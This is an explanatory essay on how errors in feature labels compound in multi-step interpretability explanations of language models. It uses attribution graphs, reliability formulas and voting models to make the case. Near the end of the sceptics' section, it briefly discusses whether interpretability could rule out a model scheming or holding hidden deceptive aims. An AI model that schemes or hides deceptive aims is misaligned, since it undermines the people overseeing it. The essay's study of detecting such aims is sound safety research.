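# How errors in feature labels compound in multi-step explanations of language models

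## Feature labels, attribution graphs and the stories built from them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. For a language model, a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, the explanation is often a short causal account. For example, one part of the model responded to the name of a city, another supplied the state, and together they made the model more likely to produce a particular word. Researchers write these accounts by finding the internal parts that were active, naming each in plain language, and joining the names in order. Each name is an interpretation that can be wrong, so an account with eight names can go wrong in eight places. This raises the question of whether a long account is probably false, whether overlapping evidence makes it more reliable, or whether experiments on the model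 can establish whether each step is correct.

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, as a person would, going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. To find out which, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave almost exactly this prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

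### From active features to a graph

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token using many neurons. Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

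*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that describes the method, gets around this with a transcoder. A transcoder is a second, smaller network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, under a penalty that keeps only a few of its units active at any moment. These units often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a place. A *feature* is a unit of this sort, treated as one step of the computation. It can be a neuron, but more often it is a direction found by a trained dictionary such as a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones.

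The largest transcoder trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the average is 88. The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, so roughly 900 to 2,400 features would be active on a prompt of that length.

An *attribution graph* maps how those features act on one another for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens, and "error nodes" that represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge from a source to a target is weighted by the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The method freezes the model's attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. This makes the direct effects linear, so the input to any feature is the sum of its incoming edges, and a researcher can read off how much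 of the input to a "Texas" feature came from "Dallas" features. Because attention is frozen, the graph does not show why the model attended where it did. This is one of several omissions that affect whether correct labels produce a correct explanation.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescales the edges coming into each node so that they sum to one. It then multiplies these shares along every path and adds up the paths. Suppose "Dallas" features supply half of the input to a "Texas" feature, and that feature supplies a fifth of the input to the output "Austin". The path through Texas then gives "Dallas" an influence of one tenth on the answer. With A as the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

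B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² collects the two-step paths, A³ the three-step paths, and so on. Nodes with little influence on the output drop out. Ameisen and colleagues report that the default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and give up about 20% of the behaviour explained. How many nodes survive is a matter of choice: for one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55, a looser one 236 and a harsher one 27.

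### Labels

A *label* is a short description of what a feature, or a group of features, responds to or promotes. To write one by hand, a researcher reads the text snippets on which the feature was most active, looks for what they have in common, and checks which output tokens the feature makes more or less likely. Features near the input are easy to label because they tend to respond to one word or a family of related words. Features near the output are also easy because they raise the probability of particular tokens. By convention, their labels begin with "say", as in "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. For these, Ameisen and colleagues also looked at what the features were connected to before labeling them. They sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

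Later work automates the job anyway, because of the hours it takes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, hand it to GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, and use it to annotate graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five snippets with the activating words marked, the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt under study, with an instruction to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity. It returns a label of one to five words and a line of elaboration. These are some of the labels it wrote for the Dallas prompt:

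| Label | What the feature is active on | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (state) | Texas and its cities and counties | "Texas", "TX", "Texan" |
| Dallas (city) | Dallas and local names around it | none given |
| capital (economics) | the word "capital" in texts on finance and production | none given |
| City / city-list | names of major cities, often in lists | "Seattle", "Chicago", "London" |
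| say capital city | small words such as "in" and "from" before a place name | "Washington", "Beijing" |
| say "governor" | names of states and state officials | "governor" |

Patel and colleagues then looked at the features themselves. They judged the Texas label faithful, and found that the city feature responds to a mixed bag of cities from New York to Mumbai. The odd one out is "capital (economics)". Its snippets really are mostly about economic and social matters, so as a description of the feature the label is fair. But the Dallas prompt has nothing to do with loans or production, and the feature is presumably active just because the word "capital" is there. A label can fit a feature's record over thousands of texts and still be a poor guide to what the feature is doing on this one. (Researchers grade labels with a label score, which measures how well a label predicts a feature's activations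 or effects. It is not the probability that the label is true.)

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that top snippets and promoted tokens, the raw material for feature labels, show what happens at the token where a feature is active but leave out its dependence on much earlier words and its influence on much later ones. Their pipeline instead records how much of each feature's activation traces back to each word of the prompt and how much the feature adds to each candidate next word. It then groups features for which these values are similar. One language model proposes descriptions of each group, a second tries to predict the values from each description alone, and the pipeline keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values.

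ADAG groups features before describing them. Patel and colleagues describe the features first, and the model that groups them receives only the descriptions, so in their method a wrong label can also put a feature in the wrong group.

### Supernodes and the story

A *supernode* is a set of features in an attribution graph that play the same role on the prompt and share one label. In an acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues group three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Researchers who group features by hand tolerate fairly loose matches. One supernode for the basketball player Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name, because the feature shares the one facet that matters for the prompt.

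In the automatic version, GPT-5 mini makes three passes. It first proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, then goes through the rest in batches of 50, assigning each feature to a group or leaving it out, and finally merges duplicate groups and drops those that seem irrelevant to the prompt. It is instructed not to mix features for a thing with features for saying it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" should go in separate groups.

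Grouping features into supernodes compresses a graph severely. On the denser graphs of Patel and colleagues, which had about 585 features each after pruning, the full pipeline grouped about 208 features into about eight supernodes. Human annotators working on the same 15 prompts had grouped about 34 features into six or seven. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person working by hand can usually understand the overall picture of a graph within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. The pipeline costs around five cents for a heavily pruned graph and sixty cents for a dense one.

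In the Dallas graph for Haiku, the main paths run through five supernodes, labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A *story* is the multi-step account that comes from joining labels along the paths of a graph. In this story, the name Dallas activates features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. These two groups of features together activate features for saying "Austin", which promote the model's output, "Austin". A *link* is one step of a story, a labelled node together with its claimed effect on the next node, and this story has five links.

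The two-step explanation is already a simplification, because the graph also has direct connections from "Texas" and from "say a capital" to the output, and shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass "Texas". So Haiku partly works out the answer in two steps and partly recalls it from memory. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report the same mixture in Gemma-2-2B.

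The number of steps in an explanation, and so the number of places where it could fail, also depends partly on how the graph is drawn. On an analogy prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In another graph of the per-layer kind, one path consisted of seven consecutive features about Copenhagen. Grouping also changes the number of steps. When Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, one cluster was labeled "Dallas Texas", where an earlier hand-made graph of the same model had separate nodes for Dallas and Texas.

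### When is a story right?

The people who make these graphs present them as hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues say that a graph describes a substitute for the model, so conclusions about the model itself need experiments that change its features and observe the effects. They settle their labels and groups before they see the results of those experiments. They call the brief labels in their interface "very rough interpretations" and estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The multi-lab group writes of "circuit hypotheses" that researchers should validate and refine, and adds that each graph covers a single prompt and is not a general account of how the model works. Patel and colleagues also treat the technique as a way to generate hypotheses.

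A hypothesis with five or ten parts can be right in more than one sense, so estimates of how often stories are right are hard to interpret unless they specify which one. Under the *strict standard*, a story is right only if every label in it is true. Under the *conclusion standard*, it is right if its net conclusion is true, even if some of the labels are not. Under the *share standard*, it is right if at least a stated share of its labels, say 80%, is true. *Story accuracy* is the probability that a story is right under the specified standard.

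Suppose the features labeled "say a capital" in the Dallas story actually promote place names of every kind, and the researcher mislabeled them because the place names in the top snippets happened to be capitals. (Ameisen and colleagues made a similar mistake with arithmetic. Because of what came next in the texts, they thought a feature represented a sum ending in 5, when it actually detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9.) The story then fails the strict standard, although its conclusion that the model reached Austin by way of Texas is still true. Four of its five labels are true, so it passes a share standard of 80% but would fail one of 90%.

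If the "say a capital" label was correct but the features labeled "Texas" respond to the American South in general, four of the five labels are still correct, so the story still passes the share standard at 80%. But it fails the conclusion standard, because the Texas step was the conclusion. The position of an error therefore doesn't affect the result under the share standard, though it mostly determines the result under the conclusion standard.

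Whether a mistake makes the conclusion false also depends on how much the conclusion claims. "Something about Dallas led the model to Austin" would still be true with either mistake, while "The model used no shortcut" is false even if all five labels are true.

Any count of errors also depends on how exact a label has to be. One of the Texas-related features that Lindsey and colleagues found on this prompt responds to text about law and government in the state. The label "Texas" is true of that feature but loose. "Texas law" would be more exact, but it would name something that hardly matters to the prompt. A strict grader might therefore reject "Texas", while a grader concerned with what matters to the prompt might reject "Texas law".

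The other choice is whether to count the labels of supernodes or of individual features. The Dallas story has five supernode labels, but each summarises the labels of its member features. The heavily pruned graphs that Patel and colleagues made for 100 prompts of this type had an average of about 27 grouped features. Under the strict standard, which requires every label to be true, counting 27 labels instead of five makes a great difference.

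## The view that long stories are probably wrong

Suppose that each of the 27 labels on a heavily pruned graph has a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one label makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 27 are true is only about one in four. The case against long stories rests on this arithmetic, which makes a story with many labels likely to contain an error even when each label is only slightly unreliable.

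### The serial formula

The arithmetic comes from the theory of reliability in engineering, and the philosopher William Wimsatt applied it to reasoning. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, considered a theorem that takes m operations to derive, where an operation is either choosing an assumption or applying a rule. Let e be the probability that any one operation goes wrong. The first is right with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, the second is right in the same fraction of the cases where the first is right, so both are right with probability (1 − e)². Every further step multiplies the result by 1 − e again:

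P(all m steps right) = (1 − e)^m

Unless e is exactly zero, this falls with every step and approaches zero as m grows. "Fallible thinkers should avoid long serial chains of reasoning," Wimsatt concluded. (He also had a remedy, independent routes to the same result, which the defenders of long stories take up.)

He also pointed out that an argument that can fail at any step is less reliable than its weakest step, unless every other step is certain. This corrects the familiar saying that an argument, like a chain, is only as strong as its weakest link. A real chain breaks at its weakest link, which releases the tension on the others, but a false second step in an argument leaves the seventh as likely to be false as it was before. Suppose a story relies on ten labels, one with a 10% chance of being wrong and nine with a 1% chance each. The story's reliability is 0.90 × 0.99⁹, or about 82%, rather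 than the 90% that the chain metaphor implies. Even if a researcher made the doubtful label certain, the figure would only rise to 91%.

For a story about a language model, m is the number of labels and e is the *label error rate*, the probability that a given label is wrong. Under the strict standard, story accuracy comes out as follows:

| Label error rate | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
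| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

These error rates are illustrative, since the real rate has to be measured. If 5% of labels are wrong, the five supernode labels in the Dallas story have a 77% chance of all being right. For the 27 feature labels in a heavily pruned graph, the chance is 25%. The denser graphs of Patel and colleagues had about 208 grouped features each. At that size, the chance is 12% even with a 1% error rate, and about one in 43,000 with a 5% error rate.

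The table overstates the accuracy of long stories in two ways. First, it counts only labels, but each link also includes the claim that the labelled node affects the next one, which can be false even when the label is true. If labels and effects are each wrong 5% of the time, a five-link story contains ten claims, and the chance that all of them are true is 60%, compared with 77% for the labels alone.

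The table also gives every label the same error rate. Wimsatt made this assumption for simplicity and noted that unequal rates lead to qualitatively similar results. But for a given average error rate, a story is most likely to be right when the rates are equal, because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. Real rates are presumably uneven, since middle-layer features are the hardest to label. If two middle-layer labels in a ten-label story were each wrong 25% of the time and the other eight were never wrong, the average error rate would still be 5%, but the story would be right 56% of the time instead of 60%.

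### How long a story can be

A researcher can also start from the accuracy she wants and ask how many labels she can afford. If T is the target, she needs (1 − e)^m to be at least T. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − e), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≤ ln(T) / ln(1 − e)

For a target of 80% and an error rate of 5%, the limit is 4.35, so the longest acceptable story has four labels. The Dallas story has five, so it misses the target. At an error rate of 1% the limit rises to 22 labels, and at 10% it falls to two. For a target of 50%, the limits are 13 labels at a 5% error rate and 68 at 1%. When the error rate is small, the maximum length is roughly inversely proportional to it, so halving the error rate about doubles the length.

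The same formula gives the highest error rate per label, e = 1 − T^(1/m), at which a story of m labels still has probability T of being entirely true. For an 80% chance that every label is true, a ten-label story needs an error rate of at most about 2.2%, and a 27-label story needs at most about 0.8%.

Grouping features shortens a story, which lowers m, but each label then has to be true of a more varied set, which can raise e. Going into finer detail has the opposite drawback. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* says that explaining a model at the most granular level takes fewer assumptions and can give more confidence, but makes the path from low-level details to complex behaviour much longer. Under the formula, splitting every step in two helps only if each half is wrong less than about half as often as the original step. Five steps with a 5% error rate each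 give a 77% chance that the whole story is right, while ten steps with a 3% error rate each give 74%.

### The looser standards

So far, a story has counted as correct only if every label in it is true. The average number of wrong labels in a story, m × e, sounds much less alarming. It is 0.5 for ten labels with a 5% error rate, and 2 for twenty labels with a 10% error rate.

The share standard builds on this average. Suppose the required share is 80% and the error rate is 10%. A ten-label story then passes with up to two wrong labels. The probabilities of zero, one and two errors are 35%, 39% and 19%, so the story has about a 93% chance of passing. For a twenty-label story the chance is 96%. Longer stories do better here because the proportion of wrong labels approaches 10% as the story grows, and the standard allows 20%. Under the share standard, length is harmful only when the error rate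 is higher than the standard allows. If the error rate were 30%, for example, the chance of passing would fall from 53% with five labels to 24% with twenty.

Under the conclusion standard, whether a long explanation is right depends on how its errors combine. In a simple case, each link in a chain claims only that one node promotes or suppresses the next. Two sign errors cancel, so the conclusion about the net direction is true whenever the number of sign errors is even.

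To find the probability, score each link +1 if its sign is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average score of a link is (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. Multiplying the scores of all the links gives +1 when the net direction is right and −1 when it is wrong, and with independent errors the average of this product is (1 − 2e)^m. If p is the probability that the net direction is right, the same average is also p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Setting the two equal gives

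p = (1 + (1 − 2e)^m) / 2

At an error rate of 10%, the three standards compare as follows:

| Standard | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step right | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| At least 80% of steps right | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Net direction right | 66% | 55% | 51% |

A story with ten links gets the net direction right 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. All ten links are right only 35% of the time. In the remaining cases, about 20% of the total, the net direction is right only because the errors cancel. If a researcher relied on one of these stories and changed a feature between two wrong links, the output would move in the opposite direction from the one she predicted.

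The sign model fits only some stories. The edges in an attribution graph have calculated signs, so a sign error would have to come from somewhere else, such as a difference between the transcoder and the real model, or a supernode whose features have opposite effects. Errors about content mostly don't cancel. If the "Texas" features respond to the American South, a second mistake about "capital" won't make it true that the model reached its answer through Texas.

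### How much precision sceptics ask for

Sceptics of detailed reverse engineering also think that explanations have to be very accurate to be useful, though mostly for a different reason. An influential version of their case appears in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a debate from December 2023, more than a year before *Circuit Tracing*. The participants discussed how good an explanation of part of a model has to be. Buck Shlegeris suggested that the standard might be "many nines of reliability". Ryan Greenblatt estimated about 99% for large models, using what he called napkin math. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thought this was too demanding.

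The 99% refers to how well a model still predicts text after researchers replace part of it with what their explanation says that part would do. The scale runs from a crude baseline, such as guessing words by their overall frequency, up to the full model. Greenblatt estimated that a loss of just over 2% on this scale would take GPT-4 down to the level of GPT-3.5, its predecessor. An explanation that kept 90% of the performance might therefore cover only the grammar and common facts that much weaker models also handle, and miss whatever made the newer model more capable or more dangerous. The best example Nanda could offer at the time was an explanation of a copy-suppressing attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It recovered 77% of the head's contribution, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40%.

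This is a different quantity from the share of labels that are true, so Greenblatt's remaining 1% can't be used as e in Wimsatt's formula. A label can be true and still account for little of what its feature does. In the dialogue, Shlegeris said that a neuron active on French text might do something inexplicable that happens to occur only in French. Greenblatt pointed out that a model could have many such neurons, which can't all be doing the same job, so much of each one's usefulness probably lies in what the label "French" leaves out.

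In a comment below the dialogue, Greenblatt came closer to the view that long explanations are probably wrong. He expected imperfect understanding to "bite pretty hard" when researchers study connections between features, particularly as the effects get smaller, for instance because a path has more than one step. He didn't calculate how fast the problem grows, and weak effects seem to have worried him at least as much as accumulating errors.

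AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that it is probably intractable to set out a model's reasoning step by step. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. Compressing that much information into a paragraph loses the unusual cases, which is often where the risks are. The argument is weaker against explaining a single output, because an attribution graph covers one prompt and has far less to compress. It still applies to some extent, since eight supernodes may stand in for hundreds of features. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to the general worry by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and so ought to be easier to understand than living things. That is a reason to think researchers can find their mistakes,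 but not a reason to expect fewer of them.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes models as having some legible structure that drives the main aspects of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on understanding the structure but little on the heuristics. If this is right, a story may describe the structure correctly and still predict behaviour poorly where the heuristics determine the output.

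*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025 and by an OpenAI researcher, defends the ambitious goal but acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests the field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. One kind of test it proposes applies directly to labels. Researchers predict a feature's activations from its description alone, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and check whether the model performs as well as before. Doing this for many features at once would show the combined effect of their errors without assuming that the errors are independent. The author sees the zeros as a reason to keep working towards harder tests, but they are also a reason to doubt that a plausible set of labels would pass such a test today.

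Full understanding is far off even for very small models. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 failed. ARC sets a high standard, since an explanation has to amount to an estimate of the model's loss (its average error on the task) derived from how the model works. Nobody claims that the Dallas story does this for Haiku. But the result suggests that an account can seem to make sense of a model long before it meets such a strict standard.

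### Is the strict standard too strict?

Few people who use a story need every label in it to be true. Rohin Shah, commenting on the 2023 dialogue, agreed that circuits were nowhere near 99% but doubted that they had to be for the work to have practical value. Sam Marks, another commenter, gave an example from image classification. Researchers had only a rough idea of what certain attention heads dealt with, such as texture or location. They switched off the heads that seemed most likely to carry misleading cues, and the classifier then generalised in the way they wanted. Greenblatt guessed that the task was easy enough to do without a substantial part of the model, so the example may not extend to harder tasks.

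Nanda's more recent position is similar to Shah's. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him recorded in July 2025, describes the hope as picking up, 90% of the time, 90% of the concepts a model is using, with other techniques to fill the gaps. Missing a concept is different from mislabeling one, but the tolerance for error is similar, and the share standard supports it. At a 10% error rate, a twenty-label story has a 96% chance of getting at least sixteen labels right, so it may be quite a good rough sketch of what happened in the model.

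Nobody knows which labels in a rough sketch are wrong. A reader usually wants to draw a particular conclusion from a story, and that conclusion may depend on only some of the labels. If it depends on k of them, the chance that all k are true is (1 − e)^k, where e is the error rate per label, however long the rest of the story is. At a 5% error rate, a conclusion that rests on three labels out of ten has an 86% chance of being properly supported, compared with 60% for the whole story. Requiring every label in the story to be true is too strict for a conclusion like this. But the researcher has to name the three labels before she finds out which labels are wrong, because otherwise she could excuse any error by calling it irrelevant.

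Some conclusions, such as "the model used no shortcut" or "nothing in this computation served a hidden aim", depend on every part of the model, including those the story leaves out. Greenblatt argued in the dialogue that if researchers explain most of a model's components and find nothing wrong, the scheming could be in the rest. Nanda resisted the 99% standard in general, but he thought researchers would have to meet a "99.9% style bar" to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and finding no deceptive ones.

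## The view that redundancy and cross-checks protect long stories

Wimsatt's serial formula describes an argument with only one route to its conclusion, and his remedy was to have several. The best-known image of this idea comes from *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, by the American philosopher Peirce (1868). He wrote that philosophical reasoning should form "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", as long as the fibres are numerous enough and closely connected, rather than a chain. Haack (2020) explains in *From the Chain to the Cable* that Peirce was arguing against Descartes, who modelled philosophy on mathematical proof, with each conclusion resting on a single line of inference. Peirce preferred the method of the successful sciences, which rely more on the number and variety of their arguments than on the certainty of any one.

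A story about a language model has some redundancy. The "Texas" step in the Dallas story rests on several features, each with its own snippets and promoted tokens, so a mistake about one of them doesn't necessarily make the step wrong.

### Several routes to one conclusion

Suppose k independent routes lead to the same conclusion and each fails with probability e. If any one route is enough, the conclusion loses its support only when all of them fail:

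P(all k routes fail) = e^k

If each route independently fails 20% of the time, two routes both fail 4% of the time and three all fail 0.8% of the time. A five-step story with three such routes to every step would be right 96% of the time, compared with 33% for a story with one route per step. Wimsatt pointed out that a conclusion supported by independent routes is more certain than the strongest route alone.

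Redundancy protects an explanation only if the separate routes are the researcher's ways of checking it, not the model's ways of reaching its answer. Haiku gets to "Austin" both through Texas and by a shortcut from Dallas. Having both routes may make its answer more dependable, but it doesn't make an explanation of that answer more likely to be true. If anything, the researcher has more labels to get right.

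Redundancy also limits how far a mistake spreads. Wimsatt argued that when one result in a theory turns out to be false, the error spreads through the results that depend on it until it reaches results with independent support. Most labels have such support. A researcher labels the "Texas" features from those features' own snippets, so a mistake about "Dallas" doesn't affect the "Texas" label. Middle-layer labels are less well protected, because researchers sometimes look at neighbouring nodes before choosing those labels.

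### Why a supernode label is more like a vote

The formula e^k suits proofs, because a failed proof leaves its conclusion unproved, but it doesn't suit labels, because a wrong label looks like a right one. Suppose a supernode has five members, and the researcher correctly labels one "Texas" but wrongly labels the other four "American South". One route has succeeded, but a reader who can't tell which will call the whole supernode "American South". The supernode's label therefore depends on what most of its members' labels have in common.

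The mathematician von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how far voting can help. His problem was how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail, and his solution was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the majority's result. The device that takes the vote, which he called a majority organ, has three inputs and passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. If each input is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the output is wrong when two or three inputs are:

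3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

At an error rate of 20%, this comes to 10.4%. For any odd number n of labels, the chance that the majority is wrong is

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, j) e^j (1 − e)^(n − j)

where j, the number of wrong labels, runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j labels are wrong. With five labels and an error rate of 20%, exactly three are wrong 5.12% of the time, four 0.64% and all five 0.03%. The majority is therefore wrong about 5.8% of the time. Under the "any one route" formula, the figure would have been 0.03%, about 180 times lower.

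| Error rate of each label | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 9 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

Backing each step of a five-step story with five independent labels raises story accuracy from 33% to about 74%, but that figure covers only the five supernode labels. The story now uses 25 feature labels, and the chance that all 25 are true is 0.4%.

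As the bottom row of the table shows, voting helps only if each label's error rate is below one half. Above that, every added label makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it covers choices between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Feature labels, however, can be wrong in many ways, which may help. If the wrong labels all differ from one another, the correct label can be the most common even when fewer than half are correct.

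Majority voting helps only when each voter is wrong less than half the time, so it can work on single steps but fail on whole stories. Suppose five researchers each write a five-step story, with a 20% chance of error at every step. Each story has a 33% chance of being entirely right, and thus a 67% chance of containing an error. The chance that at least three of the five stories are entirely right is only about 20%, lower than the 33% for a single researcher. If the researchers vote on each step separately, the chance that all five steps are right rises to 74%. Von Neumann likewise placed majority organs throughout his circuits, because errors that build up over a long sequence of operations leave the output no better than a coin toss.

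His formula also includes the chance that the majority organ itself fails. In a graph, the equivalent is the person or language model who reads the members' labels and names the supernode. If d is that namer's error rate and v is the chance that the vote goes wrong, the supernode's label is wrong with probability

d + (1 − 2d)v

For d = 5% and v = 5.8%, the result is 10.2%, and the accuracy of the five-step story falls from 74% to 58%. Adding members can't push the supernode's error rate below 5%, because a system is no more reliable than its last component. (Von Neumann found a harsher limit for circuits in which one vote feeds the next. If the organs fail one time in six or more, repeated voting leads to a coin toss. Supernode labels don't usually feed one another in this way.)

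### Three effects of grouping

Von Neumann's voting formula assumes that all the inputs carry the same message when everything works, but the members of a supernode usually carry different ones. For example, the most exact label for Haiku's Texas law feature differs from its neighbours' labels. Voting can therefore only test something more general, such as whether the members relate to Texas.

Grouping therefore pools evidence, shortens the story and makes the labels coarser, and all three effects can raise story accuracy. Suppose 27 features fall into five supernodes, and every feature label has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 27 labels are true is about 0.2%. If the researcher writes one label per supernode, and each is still wrong 20% of the time, story accuracy rises to 33% solely because there are fewer claims. Pooling evidence accounts only for the further rise to about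 74%, which requires the members' errors to be independent.

Coarser labels can improve accuracy without new evidence. The label "place" is true of most of the important features in the Dallas graph and would win almost any vote, but a story made of such labels would explain nothing. The pipeline of Patel and colleagues uses coarseness more sensibly. For features that belong to an irrelevant sense of a word, such as "capital (economics)" in the Dallas graph, the instructions call for a catch-all supernode, such as "capital (general)". The new name removes a misleading detail but adds no information about why the feature was active.

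Voting can also discard real information. Wimsatt describes how scientists sharpened television pictures of Mars by combining many images to average out random noise. Mars's moon Deimos moved from one image to the next, so the process removed it too. The scientists could restore it because they already knew it was there. If one feature in a "Texas" supernode actually responds to state governments in general, voting would discard its label as a mistake, and a researcher who has only the supernode's name would have no reason to check the feature.

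### Cross-checks on a single label

Some steps rest on only one or two features, which is too few for a majority vote. A researcher can instead have two labellers label each feature and keep only the labels on which they agree. Suppose each labeller is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. Even if two wrong labels always matched, only about 6% of the agreed labels would be wrong (0.04 divided by 0.68). If wrong labels matched a quarter of the time, the figure would be about 1.5%.

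The two labellers disagree about roughly a third of the features, so they agree on every step of a five-step story at most 15% of the time. A second labeller is therefore more useful for showing the researcher which labels to re-examine than for repairing a long story.

*DECODE* (2026) extends this check to three labellers. For each feature of the open model Gemma-2-9b, it takes three separately generated explanations, splits them into phrases and clusters the phrases by meaning. It counts a cluster that draws on several explanations as agreement and a phrase found in only one as divergence. This is more useful than a yes or no, because labellers may agree that a feature concerns Texas but disagree about whether it concerns Texas law. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, more simply compares new labels with the existing ones on Neuronpedia, a public website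 for browsing features. It treats the existing labels as a cross-check, not as the truth.

A second labeller given the same evidence may make the same mistake. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares labels from two language models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, using the same ten snippets per feature for both. This is the right design for isolating the effect of the model, but it would be weaker as a cross-check. For example, if the places in a feature's top snippets all happen to be capitals, both models may well write "say a capital".

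A better check for that mistake is to have one labeller describe the feature using only the snippets on which it is active, and another using only the tokens it promotes. The first would still write "say a capital", but the second would find ordinary towns among the promoted tokens and write "say a place name". The "Texas" feature in Gemma would pass, since its snippets and its promoted tokens both point to Texas.

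A mismatch doesn't always mean that a label is wrong. The "governor" feature on the Dallas prompt responds to the names of states and state officials but promotes the word "governor", so the researcher needs both descriptions. Promoted tokens are also less informative for middle-layer features, which may act mainly through other features. (ADAG partly avoids this by tracing each feature's effect on the candidate next words of the prompt.)

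The pipeline of Patel and colleagues uses both kinds of evidence but doesn't check one against the other. Its instructions tell GPT-5 mini to rely mainly on the snippets and to use the promoted tokens only when they form a clear pattern. The result is a single label, so a researcher reading it can't see whether the two kinds of evidence conflicted.

### Testing the idea on automatic groups

Patel and colleagues present this pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, which tested automation, not redundancy. But the paper compares supernodes of very different sizes, so it is somewhat relevant to whether larger groups get better labels. When GPT-5 mini sorts the feature labels into supernodes, it receives the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, but not the features' layers, positions in the text or connections to each other.

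The comparison used 15 graphs that human annotators had already grouped, along with random groupings of the same features. For every supernode, a language model described each member and a second model condensed the descriptions into one. Patel and colleagues tested the condensed descriptions in two ways. In feature detection, a language model acting as judge reads the supernode's description and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one that belongs. In text detection, the judge reads ten snippets and must find the five that activate a member of the supernode. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

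| Grouping | Features per supernode | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, top 150 | 9.4 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| Pipeline, top 200 | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | not given | 22.1% | 54.7% |
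| Guessing | not applicable | 10% | 50% |

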